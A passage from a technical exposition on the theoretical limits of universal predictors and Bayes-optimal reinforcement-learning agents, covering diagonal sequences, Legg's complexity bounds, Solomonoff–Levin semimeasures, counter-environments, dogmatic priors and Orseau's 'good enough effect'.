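A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This is a more modest goal than learning the sequence, since a forecaster could be calibrated without ever being confident. However, the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1985 that every statistical forecasting system has sequences on which it is not calibrated, as Legg (2006) reports in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

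The diagonal sequence shows why. Suppose it continues with a 0 whenever the forecast probability of a 1 is above 0.5, and with a 1 otherwise. The frequency of 1s is then 0 on the steps with a forecast above 0.5 and 1 on the rest. At least one of these two groups of steps is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at least 0.5.

The failure can be invisible in the overall averages. Laplace's rule gives forecasts close to 0.5 on the alternating sequence, and half of the symbols are 1s. The failure appears only when the steps with forecasts above 0.5 are considered separately. A bettor could identify those steps in advance and would win every time by betting on 0.

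### How long a predictor has to be

Dawid also remarked that a forecasting system for a family of probability distributions must be more complex than a system for any single member of the family. Legg notes that Dawid did not specify a measure of complexity, and Legg uses Kolmogorov complexity. For simplicity, he considers predictors that output one symbol instead of a probability and that halt on every finite sequence.

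For any single computable sequence, there is a predictor that always outputs the correct next symbol, because it contains the program that generates the sequence. A short predictor can also learn sequences far more complex than itself. For instance, a predictor that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with 0s forever. These examples raise the question of whether one short predictor could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

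Legg's Lemma 3.3 rules this out. For every predictor $p$, there is a computable sequence $\omega$ such that $p$ is wrong at every step and

$$K(\omega) \leq K(p) + c ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $p$. To generate $\omega$, a program runs $p$ on the symbols so far, writes the opposite of its output, and repeats. The program consists of the shortest program for $p$ and a fixed set of instructions for the loop. The constant $c$ is the length of those instructions, so it depends on the programming language but not on the predictor.

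It follows that a predictor must be long if it is to learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Legg states this as Theorem 4.3. Suppose $p$ learns every sequence with a complexity of at most $n$ bits. It does not learn its own diagonal sequence $\omega$, so $\omega$ must have a complexity of more than $n$. By the lemma, $K(p)$ is at least $K(\omega) - c$, and therefore

$$K(p) > n - c .$$

A predictor with a short program always fails on some sequence that a short program can generate. Its diagonal sequence is one, because generating it takes little more than the predictor's own program.

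Lemma 4.2 shows that about $n$ bits are also enough. Some programs of up to $n$ bits write infinite sequences, and the rest stop or stall. Let $h$ be the number that write infinite sequences. Legg's predictor has $h$ built in and works as follows.

1. After $k$ symbols, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel.
2. It waits until $h$ of them have each written at least $k+1$ symbols. This always happens, because $h$ of the programs never stop writing.
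3. Among these, it picks the first program whose output matches the $k$ symbols so far, and predicts that program's next symbol. If none matches, it outputs a fixed symbol.

Programs that stop or stall can cause early mistakes, but there are only finitely many of them, so beyond some length only the $h$ infinite sequences are left. Eventually each of these except the true one differs from the data, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of up to $n$ bits, so $h$ can be written in about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. To learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, a predictor therefore needs at least 1,000 bits minus a constant, and about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough.

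The number $h$ takes up most of this predictor's length, and no program can compute $h$ from $n$ in general. If one could, the predictor would only have to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and for large $n$ a predictor that short would contradict Theorem 4.3. Legg therefore proves that a suitable predictor exists without providing a way to build one.

Legg also shows that for large $n$, no particular program can be proved to be a suitable predictor. Suppose a consistent formal system contained such a proof. A short program could then search through all proofs in the system until it found one, and output the predictor named in it. Apart from a fixed part, this program only needs to store $n$, so the predictor would have a complexity of roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, which again contradicts Theorem 4.3. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language,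 such proofs become impossible once $n$ reaches around 1,000.

How serious these limits are depends heavily on computation time. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. This bound grows quickly, reaching about $10^{30}$ steps at $n = 100$. After seeing $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, then predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. The predictor's diagonal sequence also has a short program, but any program that writes it needs at least $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th symbol for infinitely many $n$.

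This does not help a predictor that has to run in a reasonable time. Flipping an output takes almost no computation, so the diagonal sequence for a fast predictor can be generated almost as fast as the predictor runs. Legg notes that a version of Theorem 4.3 therefore also holds for complexity measures that take time or memory into account.

### The same bound for agents

Lemma 3.3 carries over to agents with hardly any change. A program for the counter-environment $\nu_\pi$ consists of the shortest program for $\pi$ and a few fixed lines. So

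$$K(\nu_\pi) \leq K(\pi) + c .$$

Suppose a computable policy $\pi$ is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment of complexity at most $n$. It fails in $\nu_\pi$, so the complexity of $\nu_\pi$ must be more than $n$, and therefore $K(\pi) > n - c$. An agent with a 5,000-bit program always has a counter-environment of at most $5{,}000 + c$ bits. The counter-environment could be much simpler, as it was for the two-hypothesis learner, where it only had to count rounds.

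A simple agent's counter-environment is therefore also fairly simple by the standard that AIXI's prior uses. The prior gives each environment $\nu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so the weight of $\nu_\pi$ is at least about $2^{-K(\pi)-c}$. A shorter agent thus gives a higher lower bound on the weight of the environment in which it fails.

Legg gives a shorter argument that powerful learning agents must be complex. He reasons that an agent has to predict which actions will lead to rewards, so limits on predictors also limit agents. This leaves open whether an agent could do well without making explicit predictions. The counter-environment argument covers such agents too, because its construction uses only the agent's actions.

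The environment in which $\pi$ fails does not have to react to its actions. If we run $\pi$ in its counter-environment, where it gets 0 at every step, and record the opposite of each action it takes, we get a fixed, computable list of actions, much like Legg's diagonal sequence. Consider an environment that, at step $t$, gives a reward of 1 for the $t$th action on this list and 0 for the other action, regardless of what happened before. At step 1, $\pi$ takes the opposite of the listed action and gets 0. Its history is then the same as in the counter-environment, so it takes the opposite of the listed action again, and so on forever. Another agent could get 1 at every step by following the list. The program for this environment is at most a constant longer than the program for $\pi$. Like the previous section's round counter, this environment only checks the agent's actions against a fixed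 list, but the construction now works for every computable deterministic agent with two actions.

### Solomonoff and Levin's attempted escape

A Bayesian mixture over all computable probability distributions would learn every computable sequence, since it gives each distribution positive prior weight. By Putnam's argument, this mixture cannot be computable, so it lies outside the class of predictors it combines. A larger class might avoid this problem if it contained its own mixture.

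Partial programs, which may run forever on some inputs, suggest that this could work, because a program that stalls leaves no output to flip.

Belot describes a predictor by Karlis Podnieks (1975) that can fail to answer. After seeing $n$ symbols, it runs the programs numbered up to $\log_2 n$ on a list of all programs until one reproduces those symbols and gives the next one, which it then predicts. If program number $N$ generates the true sequence, the search always succeeds once $n$ is at least $2^N$. Each mistake eliminates a program, so there are at most about $2^N + \log_2 n$ failures over the first $n$ symbols. The predictor's error rate therefore tends to zero on every computable sequence, whereas any predictor that always answers has an error rate of 100% on some computable sequence.

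The drawback is that the predictor produces no output on some inputs. In particular, a program for computing the predictor's diagonal sequence must stall at some point. Otherwise it would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor was always wrong, which contradicts the result about its error rate. Podnieks also proved that no predictor, even one that may stall, makes only finitely many mistakes on every computable sequence.

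Ray Solomonoff, in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a few years later, developed an approach in which every finite sequence has a definite probability, but a program may only be able to approximate it from below. For a machine that reads coin flips and writes symbols as it goes, let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that its output starts with the string $x$. If the machine can stop writing after $x$, then $\nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$ may be less than $\nu(x)$. For example, a machine might write a 1 for each head and stop writing forever at the first tail. Its output starts with 1 with probability 1/2 and never starts with 0, so half the probability is missing at the first symbol. A function like $\nu$, for which the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than that of $x$ but never more, is called a *semimeasure*. The semimeasures that come from such machines are exactly the lower semicomputable ones,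 meaning those that a program can approximate from below.

Since machines that stop writing are allowed in this class, a program can list all of its machines. A universal machine can use its first coin flips to choose a machine from the list, and the remaining flips as input for that machine. Its semimeasure $U$ belongs to the class, and for every $\nu$ in the class there is a constant $c_\nu > 0$ such that

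$$U(x) \geq c_\nu\,\nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x .$$

A Bayesian mixture with a grain of truth satisfies the same kind of inequality. Leike's example of a lower semicomputable function, in the first section, was one of these universal semimeasures. The class has a member that dominates all the others, as a mixture dominates its components, so the escape succeeds at this level.

### Why the escape fails for predictions

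The semimeasure $U$ assigns probabilities to whole strings, but a predictor needs the probability of the next symbol. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $U(x1)/U(x)$. Approximating $U(x1)$ and $U(x)$ from below does not give an approximation of this ratio from below, because the estimated ratio falls when the estimate of $U(x)$ rises. Sterkenburg proves that no other method works either, so the Solomonoff–Levin predictor, which uses these ratios, is not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter had already proved this in a different way.

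When a probability is approximated from below, a program can confirm that it is above 0.5 once the approximation passes that value, but can never confirm that it is at most 0.5, because the approximation might still rise. The proof therefore cannot simply choose the less probable symbol at each step, so Sterkenburg's construction acts only when a probability is known to be high.

Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability that $U$ assigns to a 1 after any string. That program could then build a sequence as follows.

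1. It considers longer and longer runs of 1s, and approximates the probability of another 1 after each of them in parallel. It stops when it finds a run length $t_0$ after which this probability is above 0.5. The search must succeed, because the sequence 111… is computable and the predictor learns it.
2. It writes $t_0$ ones and then a 0.
3. It looks for a number $t_1$ such that, after a further $t_1$ ones, the probability of another 1 is again above 0.5. This search also succeeds, because the sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable. It writes these ones and then another 0.
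4. It continues in this way forever.

The resulting sequence is $1^{t_0}\,0\,1^{t_1}\,0\,1^{t_2}\,0\ldots$, where $1^t$ stands for $t$ ones in a row. It is computable, so the predictor should learn it. But just before each 0, the predictor gives a probability above 0.5 to a 1. There are infinitely many 0s, so its predictions never converge to the correct symbols. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

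The construction is essentially Putnam's. His original condition required only that, after any sequence, one could compute how many further 1s would raise the probability of another 1 above 0.5, so the predictor did not have to be fully computable. Putnam thus published an argument that rules out lower semicomputable predictions before anyone had defined the Solomonoff–Levin predictor.

The predictions of $U$ are limit computable, so the class can be widened again to all limit computable predictors, but this class has no universal predictor either. A function is limit computable exactly when a program can compute it with an oracle that answers every question about whether a program halts. Given a limit computable predictor, a program with this oracle can run it and repeatedly choose a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most about 0.5. The resulting sequence is limit computable,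 and the predictor does not learn it. A stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs with the first oracle, gives a larger class with the same problem, and so does each further oracle built this way. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs together cover every level of this hierarchy. Choosing the less probable symbol works against predictors that are computable with an oracle, and breaking up runs of 1s works against predictors that are only lower semicomputable with one.

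The Solomonoff–Levin predictor still learns every computable sequence, much as Lattimore and Hutter's incomputable agent succeeds in every deterministic computable environment. But Sterkenburg points out that if computability no longer matters, the plain mixture over computable distributions also learns every computable sequence and has the advantage of giving proper probabilities. Computability matters to anyone who wants to make a prediction, because they have to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

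### What action adds

A predictor sees the next symbol even when it guessed wrong, so it learns what the right guess would have been. An agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it may never learn what another action would have earned.

This doesn't affect the lower bound on an agent's length, but Legg's method for showing that about $n$ bits are enough no longer works without changes. His predictor follows the first program that fits the data. An agent that chose its model of the environment this way could get stuck with a poor action, like the Bayesian agent in the first section that went up forever and never learned that going down always gives a reward.

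A predictor cannot get stuck like this. If a wrong program fits every symbol of the sequence, its predictions are all correct, so following it does no harm. But an agent may have to try an action that looks worse under its current hypothesis to discover that the hypothesis is wrong. Lattimore and Hutter's agent does this in its bursts of random actions.

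## Why a Bayes-optimal agent must give this environment zero probability

A policy $\pi$ cannot be Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives positive weight to its own counter-environment $\nu_\pi$. If $\pi$ is computable, then so is $\nu_\pi$, and a prior over all computable environments gives it positive weight, so $\pi$ is not Bayes-optimal for that prior. An agent that can get stuck with a poor action therefore cannot protect itself by adding $\nu_\pi$, an obvious worst case, to its hypotheses. The Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture that includes $\nu_\pi$ is a different policy, which has its own counter-environment.

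It is therefore misleading to say simply that the counter-environment lies outside the agent's class. Four claims are easy to mix up:

- **$\nu_\pi$ belongs to the class of all computable environments.** This is true for every computable $\pi$.
- **The agent's prior gives $\nu_\pi$ positive weight.** This depends on the prior, and it is false for every prior under which $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal.
- **The agent correctly predicts the rewards it gets in $\nu_\pi$.** This can be true even if the prior gives $\nu_\pi$ zero weight. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that every action always pays 0. Every policy is Bayes-optimal for this hypothesis, including $\pi$, and in $\nu_\pi$ the agent's forecasts of its own rewards are never wrong.
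- **The agent acts optimally in $\nu_\pi$.** This is false whatever the prior, because $\pi$ earns 0 at every step and another policy would earn 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy, and let $\xi$ be a Bayesian mixture that gives $\nu_\pi$ a prior weight $w > 0$. Then $\pi$ is not Bayes-optimal for $\xi$.

The proof below adapts Leike's proof of a related theorem by Laurent Orseau, discussed later in this section. Let $\pi$ act in $\nu_\pi$, so that every reward is 0. Let $z_t$ be the probability under the mixture that the first $t$ rewards are all 0 if $\pi$ chooses the actions.

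1. The weight of $\nu_\pi$ never falls below $w$. Under $\nu_\pi$ the zeros have probability 1, so its posterior weight after $t$ zeros is $w/z_t$. Since $z_t$ is at most 1, this is at least $w$.
2. Doing the opposite is always worth at least $w$. The policy $\bar\pi$ earns 1 at every step in $\nu_\pi$, and it can't earn less than 0 in any other environment. After $t$ zeros, its value under the mixture is therefore at least $w/z_t \geq w$.
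3. The value of $\pi$ under the mixture tends to 0. As $t$ grows, $z_t$ can only fall, but the grain of truth keeps it at or above $w$. It therefore converges to a limit $z_\infty \geq w$. After $t$ zeros, the mixture's probability that the zeros continue forever is $z_\infty/z_t$, which tends to 1. If they do continue, $\pi$ earns nothing, and if they don't, its value is at most 1. So
$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{t+1}) \leq 1 - \frac{z_\infty}{z_t} \to 0 .$$
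4. At some point the value of $\pi$ is below $w$, while the value of $\bar\pi$ is still at least $w$. So $\pi$ does not have the highest value under the mixture at every history it meets.

For example, suppose $\pi$ always goes up, so its counter-environment is down-world. The prior gives down-world a weight of 0.01 and "coin-world" the other 0.99. In coin-world, going up gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a fair coin toss, and going down always gives 0. If the agent keeps going up in down-world, its beliefs change as follows.

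| Zeros so far | Weight of down-world | Value of going up forever | Value of going down forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.481 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.430 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.393 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.139 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.044 | 0.912 |
| 12 | 0.976 | 0.012 | 0.976 |

The proof uses the point where the value of $\pi$ falls below 0.01, which takes 13 zeros here, but going down is already better after six. With the discount $\gamma_k = (1/2)^k$, the Bayes-optimal agent for this mixture goes up six times and then tries down. In down-world, it earns every reward after that.

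This agent has a different counter-environment, which also gives a reward of 0 for the agent's first down. That zero rules out down-world, so the agent becomes certain of coin-world and goes back to choosing up. It then expects an average reward of 1/2 per step forever but never receives any reward. Its mixture gives this second counter-environment zero weight, as the theorem requires.

### How long the agent can hold out

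Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent's mixture gives $\nu_\pi$ the weight $w$, and the agent takes the same actions as $\pi$ for the first $n$ steps in $\nu_\pi$. With the discount $(1/2)^k$, we can make the theorem quantitative by deriving a limit on $n$.

After $t$ zeros, the agent could switch to $\bar\pi$, so its own value under the mixture must be at least $w/z_t$. The reward $j$ steps ahead has a weight of $2^{-j}$. If that step is among the first $n$, the reward can be above 0 only if the zeros have stopped by then, which has probability $1 - z_{t+j}/z_t$. All the rewards after step $n$ together have a weight of $2^{-(n-t)}$. Multiplying through by $z_t$ gives

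$$w \leq \sum_{j=1}^{n-t} 2^{-j}\,(z_t - z_{t+j}) + 2^{-(n-t)} \qquad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, n-1 .$$

Now add up these $n$ inequalities. The final terms add up to less than 1. For each $j$, most of the differences cancel, and what remains is at most $j(1-w)$, because $z_t$ starts at 1 and never falls below $w$. Since $\sum_j j\,2^{-j} = 2$, the total is less than $2(1-w) + 1$. Therefore $nw < 3 - 2w$, and

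$$n < \frac{3}{w} .$$

If the weight is 0.01, the agent must depart from $\pi$ within 300 steps, but for a weight of $2^{-100}$ the limit is about $4 \times 10^{30}$ steps. So small a weight, though positive, may make no difference for any practical length of time.

### What the proof needs

The proof never uses the computability of $\pi$, so an incomputable Bayes-optimal policy must also give its counter-environment zero weight. This matters little, because that environment runs the policy and is therefore incomputable too. But a computable policy has a computable counter-environment, which a general-purpose prior ought to cover. Therefore, no computable deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments, such as AIXI's.

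The proof requires an agent that always values future rewards. Suppose instead that only the first reward counts, and the prior gives up-world a weight of 0.6 and down-world 0.4. Going up is Bayes-optimal, even though down-world, the counter-environment of the policy that always goes up, has a large positive weight. In down-world, the agent would learn its mistake after one step, but later rewards don't count.

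The same proof applies to every deterministic environment, not just $\nu_\pi$, in which $\pi$ earns only zeros from some step onwards while the best achievable value stays above some fixed positive level. One example is the environment from the previous section that uses a fixed list of actions. Another copies up-world for a million steps and then becomes $\nu_\pi$, and it is computable if $\pi$ is. If $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal, its prior must give zero weight to all of these environments, so its class leaves out infinitely many.

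### When the agent's own action pays something

So far, the reward for $\pi$'s own action has been 0. Suppose instead that $\pi$ always goes up and that $\nu_\pi$ gives a reward of 1/2 for up and 1 for down. The agent also considers one rival hypothesis, in which up gives 1/2 but going down once makes that reward and every later one 0. The agent assigns weight $w$ to $\nu_\pi$ and $1 - w$ to the rival.

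Going up forever is worth 1/2 under both hypotheses. Going down forever is worth 1 if $\nu_\pi$ is true and 0 if the rival is, so its value under the mixture is $w$. A plan to go down later has a value between $w$ and 1/2. If $w$ is below 1/2, the only Bayes-optimal policy is to go up forever. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 1/2 after every up, so going up never changes the weights.

If $\nu_\pi$ is the true environment, this agent's class contains it, perhaps with a weight as high as 0.49. The agent predicts every reward correctly from the first step. But it earns 1/2 forever when it could earn 1, so it is not weakly asymptotically optimal. It is cautious only because it wants to avoid a trap, and the true environment has none.

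In the similar example in the first section, the agent could lose at most one reward by trying down, so a more patient agent would have been readier to try it. Patience doesn't help here, because under the rival hypothesis the agent would lose all future rewards. The loss need not be permanent to deter an agent with a short horizon. With the discount $(1/2)^k$, a rival environment that gives reward 0 for only 20 steps after a down still deters the agent unless $w$ is above about 0.4999998. Leike notes that a prior can lock in a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon even when the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always return to any of them.

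The size of the reward for $\pi$'s own action limits the weight $w$ that the agent can give to $\nu_\pi$. Let $\nu_\pi$ give reward $b$ for that action and 1 for the other. By the same argument as before, the value of $\pi$ under the mixture tends to $b$ as the rewards of $b$ continue, while the value of $\bar\pi$ is always at least $w$. So $\pi$ can be Bayes-optimal only if $w \leq b$, which gives the zero-weight theorem when $b = 0$. Conversely, if $w \leq b$, we can give the rest of the weight to a second environment that gives reward $b$ until the first departure from $\pi$ and 0 from then on. Following $\pi$ is then worth $b$ and departing at once is worth at most $w$, so $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal.

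This also shows how much an agent benefits from having the true environment in its class. Let the true environment $\mu$ be deterministic, with prior weight $w$. Its posterior weight never falls below $w$, so some policy is always worth at least $w V^*_\mu$ under the agent's mixture, and a Bayes-optimal agent expects at least that much. By the convergence theorem from the first section, its expectations approach the true value of its policy. In the long run, the agent therefore gets at least a fraction $w$ of the best achievable value, and the example with $b = w$ shows that no larger fraction is guaranteed. If the prior weight is one in a million, the agent is guaranteed only a millionth of the best achievable value.

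### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can have the same effect as this two-hypothesis class while giving positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment. They call it a *dogmatic prior* because it makes the agent stick to an arbitrary policy as if it were an ideology.

Their construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$, a mixture $\xi$ over all these environments, and a small number $\varepsilon > 0$. They define an environment $\rho$ that gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, $\rho$ gives reward 0 forever. The new mixture consists of $\rho$ and $\xi$, with weights in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 99% of the weight is on $\rho$.

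These weights stay the same while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\rho$ and $\xi$ then give every history the same probability. Following $\pi$ has the same value under the new mixture as under $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ is worth nothing if $\rho$ is true, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099 in the example. So if the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$, the next action of $\pi$ is the only Bayes-optimal one.

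The new mixture includes $\nu_\pi$ with its original rewards of 0 and 1, so by the zero-weight theorem the agent can't follow $\pi$ there forever. This is consistent with the dogmatic prior result because that prior keeps the agent on $\pi$ only while the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$. As the zeros accumulate in $\nu_\pi$, that value tends to 0 and eventually falls below $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter point out that the agent departs from $\pi$ only if it expects very little reward from it. If the counter-environment instead gives reward 1/2 for $\pi$'s own action, the value of $\pi$ tends to 1/2. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the agent then never departs from $\pi$, even though its prior includes every computable environment, including the true one.

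The agent may also depart from $\pi$ too late for it to matter. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the weight of $\nu_\pi$ in the new mixture, which raises the limit of $3/w$ steps. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable $\pi$, one can choose a prior that brings the Bayes-optimal agent's initial value as close to that of $\pi$ as one likes, in every environment at once. In $\nu_\pi$ with rewards of 0 and 1, the agent's initial value can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, although the agent must eventually depart from $\pi$. If the agent's lifetime is finite, they can choose a prior that makes it follow $\pi$ to the end.

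Orseau's theorem shows that some failures of this kind occur under every prior that covers all computable environments, not just under a prior like this one, which has a particular policy built into it. In Leike's version of the proof, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives reward 1/2, and an exploratory action. Exploring leads to a run of zero rewards, after which the agent returns to the same choice. A run that starts at step $t$ is long enough that the rewards after it make up at most a fraction $1/t$ of the total remaining weight.

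Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in this environment. Each time it explored, its true value would be at most $1/t$, so its expected value at those times would tend to 0. But the environment's posterior weight stays at least $w$, and playing safe forever has value 1/2 there. The agent therefore always has an option with expected value at least $w/2$, which contradicts its optimality. So it must stop exploring after some step $t_0$.

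Another environment is identical up to $t_0$, but in it exploring leads to a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent's history is the same as before, so it never explores again and never discovers the higher reward. Its shortfall is 1/2 forever, even though its prior gives this environment positive weight. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Lattimore and Hutter report that his work disproved Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof does not require the environment to run a copy of the agent, so it also covers incomputable agents.

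Zero rewards are therefore a special case. If a Bayes-optimal agent's prior includes a deterministic environment where a fixed positive value remains achievable, the agent can't keep earning nothing there, although it can keep earning only half of what is available.

### What an agent keeps when the truth is outside its class

A Bayes-optimal agent in its own counter-environment has no grain of truth, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. A weaker guarantee still holds for predictions, stated in terms of *log loss*, which is $-\log_2 p$ when the predictor gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction, one bit for a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits for a probability of 1/1,000.

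The losses on a whole sequence $x$ add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to $x$. Let $\mu_i$ be one of the distributions in a Bayesian mixture $\xi$, with prior weight $w(i)$. Since $\xi(x) \geq w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$, the mixture's extra loss compared with $\mu_i$ is

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \big(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\big) = -\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)} \leq -\log_2 w(i) .$$

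If $\mu_i$ has a prior weight of 1/8, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\mu_i$ by at most three bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. He calls doing about as well as any predictor in the class *optimality*, and distinguishes it from *reliability*, which means converging to the truth and requires the truth to be in the class.

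In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the bound intuitively by treating the hypotheses as experts and the posterior weights as the agent's trust in them. Whenever an expert predicts better than the agent, the agent trusts that expert more, and it would copy the expert completely before its extra loss could exceed the bound.

If the true environment is in the class, this guarantee becomes absolute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a version in which the total prediction loss in an environment $\mu$ is at most proportional to $\log(1/w(\mu))$. For a deterministic sequence, the true hypothesis has no loss, so if its prior weight is 1/1,024, the mixture loses at most ten bits in total. It can therefore give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

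If the truth is outside the class, the guarantee is only as good as the best predictor in the class. The two-hypothesis learner loses about 1,737 bits over 1,000 rounds in its counter-environment. Each of its hypotheses also loses about 1,737 bits, so the bound holds easily, even though a predictor that always expected 0 would lose nothing.

Sterkenburg notes that the mixture need not converge to the correct predictions on every sequence on which some predictor in the class does. A predictor can converge so slowly that its total loss is infinite, and staying within a constant of an infinite loss does not force the mixture to converge.

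### Why there is no such guarantee for rewards

No bound on log loss limits how much reward an agent misses. The agent whose only hypothesis is that the reward is always 0 has zero log loss in its counter-environment, but it misses 1 unit of reward at every step, the maximum possible.

Another test is whether the agent earns nearly as much as it would by following the advice of any one of its hypotheses. In the half-reward example, $\nu_\pi$ amounts to the advice "always go down", and following it would earn 1 at every step. The Bayes-optimal agent earns 1/2 per step, so its total shortfall grows without limit even though the hypothesis is true and has a weight of 0.49.

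Log loss is different because all predictors face the same sequence, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. The two hypotheses differ only in what happens after the agent goes down, so an agent that never goes down can't learn which one is true.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, although the bound on its predictions does not. One result is that AIXI maximises expected reward if the environment is drawn from its prior, which they regard as close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. The other is that a modified agent, which sometimes draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts on it, is asymptotically optimal, but only if the true environment is in the class.

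### Other failures without realizability

Even for an agent that only forms beliefs, a bound on log loss leaves out a lot. Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong if no hypothesis is true:

- The posterior can oscillate forever, as it did for the two-hypothesis learner.
- The probabilities may not be calibrated. The same learner gave every round at least an even chance of paying, and none did.
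- Estimates of simple statistics, such as an average, can be arbitrarily bad.
- Estimates of hidden quantities can be wrong.
- The agent may fail to identify what causes what.

An agent can predict outcomes fairly well and still estimate their average badly. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a lottery: it pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, or it pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. In fact, the lottery never pays. Each zero has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the agent becomes almost certain of the first. It then estimates the average payout at about 10, when the true average is 0. If the prize were 100,000 instead of 100, the estimate would be about 10,000. In both cases, the probability the agent gives to the correct outcome approaches 0.9.

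The agent can also be wrong about hidden quantities. If two thermometers both read two degrees too high, but every hypothesis the agent considers is one in which they are accurate on average, more readings only make it more confident in the wrong temperature. It can get causes wrong too. Suppose hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and drownings, but none of the agent's hypotheses includes the weather. The agent may then settle on a hypothesis in which ice cream causes drowning, because it fits the data better than one in which the two are unrelated.

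### An inconsistent assumption

In most of these cases, adding the missing hypothesis fixes the problem. If the agent considers the possibility that the lottery never pays, it will soon learn the truth. Realizability may be an unrealistic assumption for such an agent, but it is at least consistent. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with game theory, where the assumption can be inconsistent because the world contains other agents that respond to the agent's choices.

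They illustrate the problem with a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong. No map of that route can be accurate. The counter-environment is less extreme, because an accurate description of it exists and any agent other than $\pi$ could use it. But $\pi$ can't use it and remain both the policy that the environment runs and the Bayes-optimal policy for its own mixture. Adding $\nu_\pi$ to the class changes the mixture, which changes the Bayes-optimal policy, which changes the counter-environment.

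*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two learning agents that model each other. If one agent widens its class to include the other's policy, its own best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from the other agent's class. A stable solution needs a class that already contains the policies that are optimal for it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that such classes exist, but their agents are not computable in the ordinary sense.

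## What random choice changes

The counter-environment works only if the agent and its stored copy give the same action on the same history, as two runs of a deterministic program do. If the agent chooses by coin toss, the copy may play up while the agent plays down. Lattimore and Hutter therefore limit their theorem to deterministic policies. They suggest that a program with a random number generator might be weakly asymptotically optimal, which would be a good way around the theorem if true randomness exists. They think this is unlikely but list the question as open.

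Legg also considers whether random choice lets predictors avoid the diagonal argument, and concludes in a short remark that it does not. A program can estimate the random predictor's probabilities by simulation and then, as in Putnam's argument, build a diagonal sequence on which the predictor is right hardly more than half the time. Neither paper works out the argument for agents, but it takes only a few steps.

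### Computing the probability of an action

*Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) defines a *probabilistic Turing machine* as an ordinary Turing machine with an extra read-only tape of independent random bits. A random policy is a probabilistic Turing machine that reads the history, uses some of the bits, and prints an action.

A policy that chooses at random may have no limit on how many random bits it needs. For example, suppose a policy tosses two coins, chooses up if they differ, chooses down if both are tails, and starts again if both are heads. It chooses up with probability 2/3. It would run forever if every toss came up heads, but that has probability 0. *Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) also allows endless runs if their total probability is 0, and defines the probability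 of an output as the total probability of the coin sequences that lead to it.

Suppose a policy halts with probability 1 on every history. A deterministic program can then compute its action probabilities to within any error $\delta > 0$ by going through the possible coin sequences:

1. For $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, it runs the policy for $m$ steps on every sequence of $m$ tosses.
2. For each $m$, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences on which the policy has printed "up", and does the same for "down". These totals, $L_{\text{up}}$ and $L_{\text{down}}$, are never higher than the true probabilities.
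3. It stops when $L_{\text{up}} + L_{\text{down}} \geq 1 - \delta$.

The search always ends because the sum of the two totals approaches 1. When it ends, at most $\delta$ of the probability is unaccounted for, so each total is within $\delta$ of its true value. In the example, four pairs of tosses leave 1/256 of the probability undecided, and the totals are 0.664 for up and 0.332 for down.

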